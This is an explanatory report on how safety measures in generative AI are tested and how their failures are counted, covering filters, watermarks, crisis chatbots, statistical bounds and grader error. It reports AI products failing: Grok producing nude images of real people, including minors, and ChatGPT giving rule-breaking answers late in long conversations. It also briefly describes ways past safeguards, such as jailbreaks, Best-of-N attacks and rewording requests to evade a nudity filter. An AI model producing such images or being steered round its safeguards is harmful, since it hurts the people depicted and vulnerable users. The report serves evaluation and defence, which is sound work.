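# Testing the Safety Measures of Generative AI Before Release and During Use, and Recording Their Failures

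## What a safety measure is and what testing one involves

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video in answer to a request. A safety measure is a technical means built into such a product to prevent, reduce or reveal a harm. One example is training that makes a chatbot decline to explain how to build a bomb. Another is an invisible mark that lets a newspaper recognise a picture as synthetic. To test a safety measure, a tester gives the product some cases in which the measure should act and some harmless cases in which it should not, then counts the mistakes of both kinds. Counting the mistakes is easier than finding cases that resemble how people will use the product, or working out which part of the product the count describes.

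### The model and the product

A model is only the trained core of a chatbot or image generator, though people often call the whole thing a model. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers, kept 37 for their definitions, and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. They found that the definitions in those documents are often ambiguous and inconsistent, particularly about where a model ends and a system begins. They define a model as trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, together with an architecture, which specifies how to compute with those numbers. They define an AI system, or "product" in everyday language, as one or more models, an interface that takes requests and returns answers, and the configuration that connects these to any other components. Under *Recital 97* of the AI Act, the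 European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, a model likewise becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface.

Products built on the same model can behave very differently. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safety measures against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. A measurement of how often Fable declines to write an attack program therefore does not show how often Mythos would decline.

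A Chinese court relied on much the same distinction in the AlienChat case, which Sun and colleagues describe. It convicted an application's developers of producing obscene material, reasoning that the components they had put around the model had led it to generate the material.

### Where safety measures sit

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lists measures that a provider might use against abusive sexual imagery: data cleaning, refusal training, prompt design, filters, usage restrictions, abuse detection, and channels for reporting harmful output. The list is about as useful for other harms.

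Before training a model, the provider cleans the training data by removing unwanted material, usually with a classifier, a program that sorts content into categories. Classifiers can also screen live traffic. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI models, points out that a classifier that misses something in the live product will also miss it in the training data. One remedy in the proceedings is to use a small, fast classifier in the live product and a larger, slower one for cleaning data, where nobody is waiting for an answer.

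After the model has learned from its data, the provider gives it refusal training, which teaches it to recognise and decline harmful requests. Data cleaning and refusal training shape the model's parameters, so their effects are part of the model itself.

System instructions, also called the system prompt, are outside the model. The product puts this text before the user's message each time to tell the model what role to play and what to avoid. An input filter checks the request before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the answer before it reaches the user. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the safety framework of xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, which describes a similar combination. According to the framework, xAI trains its models to decline harmful requests, restates its refusal policy in the system prompt, and runs filters on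 queries about weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism. The evaluation marked the framework down because it gives little detail and doesn't tie the instructions and filters to any particular level of risk, so an outside tester has little to check them against.

A filter can send a query to another model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes measures that have a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer queries on some topics. These measures activate in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and the company acknowledges that they sometimes catch harmless requests.

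Other measures govern who may use the product and how much. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the British government's AI Security Institute distinguishes between measures that stop malicious users from getting harmful output and measures that deny them access altogether. Account checks and Anthropic's vetting of organisations that want access to Mythos are of the second kind. Providers also examine records of use to detect abuse. Fifty requests from one account can reveal a purpose that no single request shows, and the provider can then suspend the account.

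The last safety measure is to mark the output with a watermark or a label attached to the file. The mark lets other people find out afterwards that a machine made the content, but it does not prevent anything.

Developers combine these measures in the hope that if one fails, another will work. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this strategy "defence-in-depth" and applies it to training, deployment and monitoring after release.

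### Providers, deployers and release

The AI Act assigns duties by role, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines the roles. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name, whether for money or free. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Suppose one company trains a language model, a second builds a counselling application on it and sells the application under its own brand, and a clinic gives the application to patients. The first company is the provider of the model, the second is the provider of the application, and the clinic is the deployer.

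A model's provider and the customers who build applications on it may each control some of the safety measures. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that AI companies apply while their models are running, finds that Anthropic runs some safety classifiers on its own servers, where they can stop a model from generating output. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents supplies a framework for checking inputs and outputs, but customers write the rules and put them into operation. OpenAI also recommends that customers use adversarial testing and identity checks, but it enforces neither. Two applications built on one model can therefore differ a good deal in what they let through, and a test by the provider will not reveal the difference.

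"Release" here means what EU law calls "placing on the market", the first time a provider makes a system or model available in the EU. *Recital 97* mentions several ways to release a model, including direct download and an application programming interface (API), through which a customer's software sends requests to the provider's computers.

The provider of a hosted service keeps running it after release, so it can quickly tighten a filter, read its logs where privacy law allows, and close accounts. With downloadable weights, the provider publishes the file of trained parameters and other people run the model on their own machines. The published model keeps the effects of data cleaning and refusal training, though a user with modest skill can often train the refusals away. System instructions, filters and account limits apply only if whoever runs the model installs them. According to IISD's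 *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that misuse of such open-weight models is harder to prevent and to trace.

The two forms of release also create different problems for testers. A provider may change a hosted service after the test, perhaps without announcing it. A downloaded file stays the same, but the tester cannot know what others will build around it, and the provider cannot reliably recall the copies if a later test reveals a fault. When people get around a provider's measures, the correction expected under the European Union regulation must be reasonable for the system, including how the provider released it.

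### Testing a measure and testing an ability

An ability test measures how well a model can do something, and the tester tries to get the best performance out of it. A test of a safety measure checks whether the product withholds, limits or flags something that the model may be able to do. The AI Security Institute runs both kinds of test on models from leading developers.

A working safety measure is easy to confuse with a model's lack of ability, because either can produce a harmless result. If an image generator never produces a convincing nude picture of a named politician, its filters may be working, or it may be bad at drawing faces. If it is bad at faces, the protection disappears when a better model replaces it. A tester can tell the two cases apart by running the same requests with the measure switched off and then on.

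*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind.

Jev is a filter that scores each prompt for harmfulness before it reaches the model. Without a filter, the model answered 349 of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, and 178 of the 200 harmful prompts in a second collection, XSTest. Jev blocked 517 of the AdvBench prompts and 181 of the harmful XSTest prompts. It also blocked 24 harmless XSTest prompts.

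The filter's score of 517 out of 520 overstates what it added, because the model had refused 171 of those prompts without help. Jev let only three prompts through, so at least 168 of its 517 blocks were on prompts that the model had refused on its own. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found the same overlap across several filters. The filters were weakest on the requests that the model was willing to answer, where this weakness does the most damage. Adding a second filter helped little, because the filters tended to miss the same requests.

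A provider therefore cannot work out how safe a product is by adding up the scores of its parts. Someone has to test the whole product, with every measure running as it does for customers. If harmful output gets through in that test, something has failed, and tests of the individual parts help to find out what.

### An image generator, a watermark and a chatbot

Safety measures differ in what counts as success, and three examples cover much of the range.

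A first example is an image generator that must not make intimate images of real people. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that early in 2026 users of Grok generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors. The European Commission, two British regulators and the Irish data protection authority opened formal investigations into sexualised AI images of this kind, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. An EU ban has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers generators built to make such images, and general ones that foreseeably and reproducibly produce them and lack reasonable and adequate safety measures.

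The ban covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person made without that person's consent. It does not cover cartoonish bodies or medical images made with consent. This makes testing difficult, because an output filter can detect a naked body but cannot determine from the image whether the person exists or has consented. A filter that blocked all nudity would pass a test made up only of forbidden requests, but it would also block a medical illustrator's permitted images.

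The second example is a watermark that must survive sharing. A watermark is a signal hidden in an image, a recording or a text, which a matching detector can find. Someone downloads a marked picture and posts it, the platform compresses it, and another user crops a screenshot and sends it on. The watermark works only if the detector still finds it in the cropped screenshot and does not mistakenly detect one in ordinary photographs. These failures happen on other companies' platforms, where the provider may never see them.

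The European Commission published the EU's voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content in June 2026. Signatories commit to marking and detection that is effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, and to testing it before release, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains. The code calls for several layers of marking. One layer, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), is digitally signed metadata, a tamper-evident record of origin attached to the file. A screenshot does not keep this metadata, but a watermark in the pixels may survive. Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* reports that the Commission has not identified any single technique that is sufficient alone.

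The third is a chatbot that must respond well to a user in crisis. A person who is thinking of suicide may say so outright, or may only hint at it after an hour of talk about work. Refusing to continue can leave the person more alone than before, so it is not a safe response. The chatbot should recognise the danger, reply with care, direct the person to human help, withhold information about methods, and keep doing so twenty messages later. Two competent clinicians might grade the same conversation differently. The chatbot should also avoid false alarms, such as giving a helpline number instead of the figures to a student who asks for suicide statistics.

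### Why one test is not enough

A test covers one version of a product at one time. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 and had replaced it with Fable 5.2 by November. At launch, Anthropic wrote that it had set its safety measures cautiously and was working to reduce false alarms. Loosening a filter blocks fewer harmless requests but can also let more harmful ones through, so earlier test results are no longer enough to show how well it works. Deployers also make changes, such as when a shop rewrites the system instructions of its customer-service chatbot.

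A product's users can change even if its developer makes no changes to it. Teenagers may start confiding in an assistant designed for office work, or it may spread to a country whose language the tests barely covered. Attackers also learn, and share what they learn. The AI Security Institute advises developers to reassess their measures regularly, even those that were strong enough at launch, because people keep devising new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a safety measure). According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found more generally that evaluations before deployment do not always predict behaviour in the real world.

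Safety tests can become less useful over time. Google's guidance for developers warns that capable models now score close to 99% on some public safety benchmarks, which leaves little room to measure improvement. If test questions get into the training data, a good score may show only that the model was trained on them. Google recommends several kinds of evaluation as a model is developed: routine checks during training, formal reviews by a separate group with closely held test data, attacks by specialist teams, and examination by outside experts. After release, the provider collects and reviews experience from actual use to find anything that needs correcting, which the AI Act calls post-market monitoring.

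A provider's statement that its product "passed safety testing" could mean that testers examined a single filter or the whole product, last year's version or the current one, using polite questions or determined attacks. To understand the statement, a reader needs to know what the testers tested, under what conditions, and what the provider did about the failures they found.

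## Turning a safety promise into a testable claim

Testers need a claim that a particular result would contradict. Suppose a provider promises that its image generator will not make intimate images of real people. Taken strictly, the promise is broken by one such image in a billion, but a looser reading lets the provider dismiss a thousand as isolated cases. A testable version would be that when adults with ordinary accounts and no technical training ask version 3 of the product for a realistic sexual image of an identifiable person who has not consented, fewer than 1 request in 1,000 produces one, with 95% confidence.

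That sentence specifies the harm, the users, the unit counted, the threshold and the confidence. It also specifies the version, because providers replace their products quickly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), which describes the product and its safety measures, is dated 8 September 2026, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a card for Images 2.6.

### Choosing what to count

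A measured failure rate can depend as much on the definition of failure as on the product. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports results from 9,000 answers per model under three definitions. The first counts only harmful answers, the second adds answers where the model should have refused but did not, and the third adds gibberish. OpenAI's GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time, so its failure rate jumps under the third definition. Google's Gemma produced almost no gibberish, but 14.14% of its answers were failures to refuse, so its rate jumps under the second.

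The unit a claim counts also matters, because generative models pick their words partly at random and the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single answer from the model Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority of 20 answers to the same prompt only 92.5% of the time. Turning the randomness down doesn't solve the problem, since *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) records failures in about 5.5% of cases even at the lowest setting.

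Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example of the problem with mixing units in a report. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts (about 1.2%) had drawn a response from its Claude 2 model that was more harmful than a standard refusal. But the testers had collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not publish how many of those were harmful. Users receive individual responses, so the rate that matters to them is the share of responses that were harmful, which cannot be calculated from the published figures.

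Results from different companies are even harder to compare. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares published outcomes from several developers. OpenAI's figure covers repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic's counts tasks, with thirty attempts at each. Google's report on Gemini counts a challenge as a success if any of 5 to 30 attempts worked.

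For the image generator, a sensible unit to count is the delivered image, since each one can hurt somebody. For a chatbot talking to a person in crisis, the unit is the conversation, because a good first reply doesn't protect them if the twentieth describes a method of self-harm. Someone worried about persistent users would count users. If each request has a 1% chance of getting past the safety measure and the attempts are independent, a user who makes 50 attempts has a 39% chance of at least one success. A regulator may care most about the number of failures per day, which is the failure rate per request times the number of relevant requests that day.

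### Five steps for an image generator

The AI Security Institute sets out five steps for evaluating measures against misuse. In the first, a developer rewrites its usage rules as requirements on the product. For example, the rule "Users may not create intimate images of people without consent" becomes "The safety measures must prevent users from creating such images." A tester can show that the product does not meet this requirement, whereas a customer who breaks the original rule has not shown that the product is faulty.

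The institute also asks developers to state which attackers they have in mind and what they are assuming. One attacker might be a teenager with a free account and a classmate's photograph. Another might be a business that sells fake nudes and can pay for hundreds of accounts. A measure that stops the teenager may barely slow the business. For a hosted generator, developers can reasonably assume that neither attacker has a copy of the model.

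Next, the developer lists the measures it plans to use. "System safeguards" limit what users can get out of the generator. They would include refusal training, a filter on requests, a check on uploaded photographs and a filter on finished images. The "access safeguards" would be identity checks and bans. The institute adds "maintenance safeguards", which keep the other measures working, for example by paying outsiders who report a new way around a filter and retraining the filter on it.

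The developer then gathers evidence that the measures are enough. It can run the product on an existing set of requests, hire people to attack it, or have another program search for weaknesses. The institute wants third parties either to gather this evidence or to assess the developer's evidence. Next, the developer plans regular reassessments. For the generator, the plan might require a new test every three months and whenever the model or a filter changes. Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim, writes down why, and gives the reasoning to outsiders to criticise.

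*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the steps for an imaginary AI assistant. Its main claim is that the assistant, with its safety measures, does not raise the expected harm above a set threshold. The assumed attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer measures how many hours skilled testers need to get a given number of harmful requests answered, rather than a failure rate, and then estimates how many novices would give up before spending that long.

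The main claim depends on smaller ones, any of which could be false. The test requests must resemble those a real attacker would make, the testers must be more skilled than the novices, the measures tested must be no stronger than those in the product, and the model must behave in the test as it does in use. The organisers test account bans separately, because a tester who is repeatedly locked out finds few weaknesses. In the main test, they tell testers when they would have lost an account and add time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account.

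This method works better for the fake-nude business, which will weigh effort against profit, than for the teenager, who does harm with a single image made in five minutes. It also depends on experts' guesses about how long people will persist, so the final risk figure can look more exact than those guesses justify. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the method as one possible approach and says other developers will probably need different thresholds.

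### Effectiveness, reliability and robustness

Testers often describe a safety measure as effective, reliable or robust. Effectiveness is how much the measure reduces the harm compared with the same product without it. Reliability is how consistently it works in ordinary conditions, across repeated attempts and different kinds of content. Robustness is how well it keeps working when someone changes the request or the output, whether innocently or to defeat it. A nudity filter could be effective on photographs of adults facing the camera, unreliable on dim or crowded scenes, and easy to defeat by asking for a "marble statue" with a colleague's face.

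The EU's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content uses the same words differently. Under the code, marking and detection are effective when people can access the detection result and understand it. The code sets no numerical metric for this, but calls for an assessment with users and suggests panel studies as one option. A detector that finds every watermark but displays "score 0.83, layer 2" would do badly on effectiveness in this sense, even though an engineer would call it highly effective.

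The code puts most of what an engineer means by effectiveness under reliability. Providers must measure how accurately the detector identifies unaltered marked content, and how that accuracy varies with the content's length, size, diversity and meaning. They must also test on unmarked content and, as far as possible, on material they did not use in development. Robustness covers ordinary changes, such as compression, cropping, screenshots, and printing and scanning. It also covers attacks, including removing a mark or copying one onto other content. Providers measure robustness with the same metrics as reliability.

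The code calls for "low error rates" but gives no number, so each provider has to choose its own threshold. Its glossary also associates "error rate" with content wrongly classified as AI-generated, which covers only false alarms. A provider that relied on the glossary alone could report a very low error rate for a detector that misses half the marks.

### Two rates that have to appear together

The failure rate is the share of cases requiring a safety measure in which the measure fails. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases in which it acts. If testers send 1,000 forbidden requests and 1,000 permitted ones, and the generator fulfils 20 of the forbidden requests and blocks 150 of the permitted ones, the failure rate is 2% and the false alarm rate is 15%.

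A generator can get its failure rate to zero by refusing every request, or its false-alarm rate to zero by having no filter. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) criticises developers of new defences for not consistently reporting how many harmless requests these defences refuse, and argues for always evaluating both rates together.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports how often the model's image generator avoided unsafe output and how often it avoided needless refusal, based on thousands of machine-written conversations. With filters on prompts and images, the rates were 96.9% and 89.9%. When the chat model could also refuse requests, they were 97.5% and 83.0%. Per thousand cases of each kind, the extra refusals prevented about 6 unsafe results and turned away about 69 more acceptable requests. A reader who saw only the safety score would not know that needless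 refusals had increased. Whether the increase was justified depends on what the six unsafe images would have shown.

### What a clean result allows

If testers send the generator 3,000 independent risky requests and it never produces a forbidden image, its true failure rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of 3,000 clean results is (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. A product with a higher failure rate would pass this test less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 0.1% the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate.

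The rule of three approximates the 95% upper bound on the failure rate as 3/n after n independent tests with no failures. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For the 3,000 tests here, the bound is 0.1%. If the product receives 100,000 risky requests a day of the kind tested, the clean result is compatible with anywhere from 0 to 100 failures a day. A single failure among the 3,000 would have raised the bound only to about 0.16%.

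Kaur calculates how often a bad product would pass. AdvBench, the collection of harmful instructions used in the Jev comparison, has 520 prompts.

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 520 prompts | Prompts needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

A set of 520 prompts is therefore good at catching common failures but nearly useless for rare ones. Kaur objects to the conclusion that safety benchmarks are worthless, and the table supports the objection for common failures. When testers are trying to tell a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, even a result of one failure in 520 prompts lowers the odds of the higher rate about sevenfold, because a product with that rate would be expected to fail about five times. When the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%,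 a result with no failures lowers the odds of the higher rate by only about a quarter. For even rarer failures, Kaur thinks developers should stop building larger prompt collections and look for other kinds of evidence.

A safety claim can't be tested without the number of failures and the number of tests. A failure rate rounded to 0% could mean 14 failures in 3,000 tests. Kaur examined nine public documents from leading developers and found only one harm rate published with both exact counts.

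All these bounds apply to requests like those in the test. If real requests differ in kind or proportion, the bounds don't apply to them until someone has weighted the results by actual use.

### When the prompts resemble each other

The rule of three assumes that tests are independent, but those in large prompt collections seldom are. A tester may write 100 templates and use a program to produce 30 variants of each by changing names, clothes and settings. If the filter recognises a prompt set "at the beach", it will probably recognise the same prompt set "at the lake", so the second result adds little information.

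Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template (0 if unrelated, 1 if identical). With 30 variants and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5. Dividing 3,000 by 15.5 gives an effective sample of about 194. The upper bound becomes roughly 3/194, or 1.5%, and the possible failures among 100,000 daily requests rise from 100 to about 1,500.

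The correction can be large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared ordinary standard errors with ones adjusted for related questions, using Anthropic models on ability tests. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the adjusted standard error was three times the ordinary one. Precision improves only with the square root of the sample size, so this is like losing about eight-ninths of the questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the difference was only 10%. Readers can't work out the size of the correction from the number of prompts, so Miller wants reports to give the number of groups as well.

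The figure of 194 is approximate. The design effect describes how much an average varies, and Kaur warns against putting the reduced number into an exact formula for independent trials. A model that represents the correlation directly, such as the beta-binomial, is better. If every answer is a success, the data contain no variation from which to estimate the correlation, so the tester has to take it from an earlier test that had failures or assume the worst case, a correlation of 1. In that case, the 3,000 prompts count as 100, and the bound is 3%.

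Attacks by people raise a similar problem. If an expert tries a hundred prompts, adjusting each one based on the last answer, Kaur counts them all as one trial. A second trial needs a fresh start, preferably by someone else.

### When few images carry a mark

The developer of a watermark knows which test images have the mark and measures how often the detector finds it, but a newspaper that gets a positive result when checking a picture needs to know how likely that result is to be right.

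Suppose a detector finds 95% of marked images and wrongly reports a mark in 1% of unmarked ones. If the newspaper checks 10,000 pictures, of which 1% are marked, the detector will find 95 of the 100 marked pictures and raise false alarms on 99 of the 9,900 unmarked ones. Of its 194 positive results, 95 are correct, or about 49%. An editor who treated every positive as proof would call 99 unmarked pictures synthetic because of false alarms.

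Only the proportion of marked images has changed since the laboratory test; the detector is as good as it was. If half the images had carried a mark, as they might in a test set, 99% of the positive results would have been right. For 95% to be right when only 1% of images are marked, the detector would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 2,000. Measuring a rate that low takes many thousands of unmarked images, so a watermark test may need far more unmarked images than marked ones.

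Negative results are much more reliable in this example, as only 5 of the 9,806 pictures without a detected mark have one. But a negative result shows only that a picture lacks this provider's mark, and the picture may still have come from another company's generator.

### Results with the measure off

The Jev comparison showed that a filter's score can overstate what the filter adds. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should publish results both with and without their safety measures. The results without them show what an attacker could gain by getting round the measures or stealing the model, while the results with them show whether the measures work on the requests tested. They found that most companies reported only one or the other.

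Bowen and colleagues' case study shows how the combination changes a judgement. They tested four models from 2024 on chemistry questions related to weapons. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, so an ability test alone would have rated them about equal. When asked openly for dangerous help, however, GPT-4o complied about half the time and o1 in 10–15% of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied in 10–15% of cases, but scored only 55% and 45% on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers conclude that o1 might be safe behind an API if OpenAI protects the model file, that GPT-4o needs stronger measures, and that the other two might be safe even if released for download.

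The figures are too rough for those conclusions, and Bowen and colleagues call the exercise a proof of concept with arbitrary thresholds. They had no access to unprotected models, so they used multiple-choice questions harmless enough for the ordinary versions to answer. The full paper, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), used only 39 dangerous requests. A model that complied with 5 of them has a measured compliance rate of 13%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 27%, which includes the 20% threshold between acceptable and unacceptable. GPT-4o's rate is well above that threshold, but the true rates of the other three models could be above or below it.

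A company might object that publishing how a model scores without its safety measures helps attackers, since a high score shows them which model is worth breaking into. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the company could state only whether the model crosses a set level of ability, or give the details in confidence to a government institute, which would publish a summary. The first option doesn't show how much the safety measures achieve, so the second is better where the hazard is serious. The objection is weak for the image generator, because people already know that such programs can draw naked bodies.

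Making an unprotected version also creates the risk that it will leak. Bowen and colleagues answer that companies can restrict access to it, which reduces the risk without removing it. Other critics think one set of results is enough, because refusals hardly matter if a model can't do the harmful thing, and its ability hardly matters if it always refuses. That would be reasonable if the model never changed and nobody attacked it, but a successor may be more capable, and users do find ways past refusals.

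The unprotected run also helps in interpreting any clean result because, as Kaur points out, a test that finds no failures is informative only if it would have found some in an unsafe product. If the 3,000 requests produce hundreds of intimate images with the filters off and none with them on, the filters had an effect. If they produce none either way, the requests were too weak to test the filters.

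### Errors by the grader

Reading thousands of outputs to decide which are failures is slow, so developers usually have another language model do it. That model misses some failures and counts some acceptable outputs as failures, and these errors affect the measured failure rate.

The measured failure rate equals the true rate times the share of failures the grader catches, plus the rate of harmless outputs times the share of those it wrongly flags. Suppose 1% of 10,000 outputs are real failures, and the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of harmless outputs. It flags 90 of the 100 failures and 495 of the 9,900 harmless outputs, so the measured failure rate is 5.85%, nearly six times the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that such errors push low rates up and high rates down. For this grader, the switch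 from overstating to understating comes at a true rate of one in three. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) derives the same relation and notes that graders remain inaccurate even with better instructions and further training.

A tester who knows the grader's two error rates can correct for the distortion. Lee and colleagues use a 1978 formula that subtracts the wrongly flagged share from the measured rate, then divides the result by the share caught minus the share wrongly flagged. In the example, (5.85 − 5)/(90 − 5) recovers the true rate of 1%. The tester estimates the error rates from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that people have also graded.

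When failures are rare, a small error in the estimate of how often the grader wrongly flags harmless outputs greatly changes the corrected failure rate. If the grader wrongly flags 5.5% of harmless outputs instead of 5%, the corrected rate drops to 0.4%. If it flags 4.5%, the corrected rate rises to 1.6%. People would have to grade more than 7,000 harmless outputs to estimate the grader's error rate to within half a percentage point. It takes less work for them to reread the 585 flagged outputs, and then a random sample of the unflagged ones to see what the grader missed.

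Missed failures matter most when the grader flags no failures at all. If it flags none in 3,000 independent tests but catches only 70% of failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.14%, compared with 0.1% for a grader that catches every failure.

The formula also assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates in the test as in the calibration set. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) found that changing only the style of the outputs could raise the share of harmful answers a grader missed by up to 24 percentage points. Graders can also make consistent errors. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of refusals by audio models, people checked 500 grades and found 43 harmless answers marked unsafe and 3 unsafe ones marked harmless. All 43 began with a clear refusal and went on to discuss the danger or suggest something legitimate, and the grader apparently marked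 them unsafe because of their topic. A chatbot that refuses curtly would therefore score better with this grader than one that refuses and then offers legitimate help.

The most pessimistic evidence comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). The researchers attacked four open-weight models with several methods and had people label 6,642 outputs that one automated grader, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. People agreed with the grader in only 1,437 cases. Four other graders did little better than chance on average on a balanced selection of these outputs. These were hard cases because the set left out everything StrongREJECT had passed, including the plain refusals that any grader gets right. For the same reason, the study can't show how many harmful outputs StrongREJECT missed. It casts some doubt on the compliance rates that Bowen and colleagues reported, because they also used StrongREJECT.

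Repeated attempts increase the chance that a grader will wrongly flag a harmless answer. One attack in the study, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and keeps the answer that a grader rates most harmful. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one false "success", even if the model never gives a harmful answer. A tester who counts failures per user or per attack campaign therefore needs a person to confirm the successes before publishing a failure rate.

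## What makes test conditions realistic

The statistical bounds in the previous section hold only for requests like those in the test. A test is realistic to the extent that its conditions match those in which people use the product. The EU's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content has signatories test marking and detection "under conditions that are representative of real-world use", but it does not define those conditions. A test may match real use well in one respect and badly in another, so it helps to compare each dimension separately.

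| Dimension | In use | In a typical simple test |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Mostly harmless, often vague, sometimes hinting at danger | Direct requests for something forbidden |
| Language | Many languages, with slang and misspellings | Correct English |
| Conversation length | One message, or hundreds over several weeks | One message |
| Files and tools | Photographs, documents, web search, connected email | Typed text |
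| Product | Model with system instructions, filters and memory | Model alone |
| Users | Teenagers, people in distress, specialists | Paid testers, or a program imitating users |
| What happens to the output | People compress, crop, translate and repost it | The tester examines it as generated |

A test is representative if its cases and settings occur in the same proportions as in actual use. A lifelike test may not meet this condition. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) tested chatbots in conversations with 30 fictional users, who had realistic vulnerabilities and were played by a language model. The users' distress followed three paths over time, with and without delusional beliefs. Even if a clinician found every conversation believable, the failure rate in such a test would not be an estimate of the failure rate in use, because nobody knows what share of a chatbot's users resemble these 30. The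 design is better suited to comparing how a model handles the same distress with and without a delusion. *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests models in simulated counselling, acknowledges that simulations may miss some of the diversity and unpredictability of real sessions.

A representative sample can look nothing like a safety test. Most of it might be requests for recipes, homework help and computer code.

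### How 5% of traffic can cause most failures

Suppose a chatbot has three kinds of conversation, with these invented failure rates:

| Kind of conversation | Share of traffic | Failure rate | Failures per 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, in English | 95% | 0.1% | 95 |
| In other languages | 4% | 2% | 80 |
| Very long | 1% | 10% | 100 |
| All | 100% | 0.275% | 275 |

The overall failure rate is the sum of each share multiplied by its failure rate: 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.04 × 2% + 0.01 × 10% = 0.275%. A provider that tests only short English chats will measure 0.1%. That figure is correct for those chats, but the other 5% of traffic causes about 65% of the failures. Testing more short English chats would only make the 0.1% estimate more precise.

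Spreading the test evenly over the three kinds would instead overstate the rate. The average of the three rates is about 4%, nearly 15 times the true rate.

The shares also matter when a provider decides what to fix. Halving the failure rate in very long conversations would prevent 50 failures per 100,000 conversations, slightly more than halving it in short English conversations would, though the short ones are 95 times as common. If very long conversations grew from 1% to 2% of traffic, replacing short English ones, the overall failure rate would rise to 0.374% even if the product stayed the same.

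### Long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safety measures work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI explained that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows, but it gave no failure rates.

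Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week, or about 1,500 per million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

OpenAI tested GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An automated grader found that 91% of the updated model's answers met OpenAI's standards, compared with 77% for the August version. On a new set of long conversations, chosen because they were likely to produce failures, OpenAI's latest models stayed above 95% reliability.

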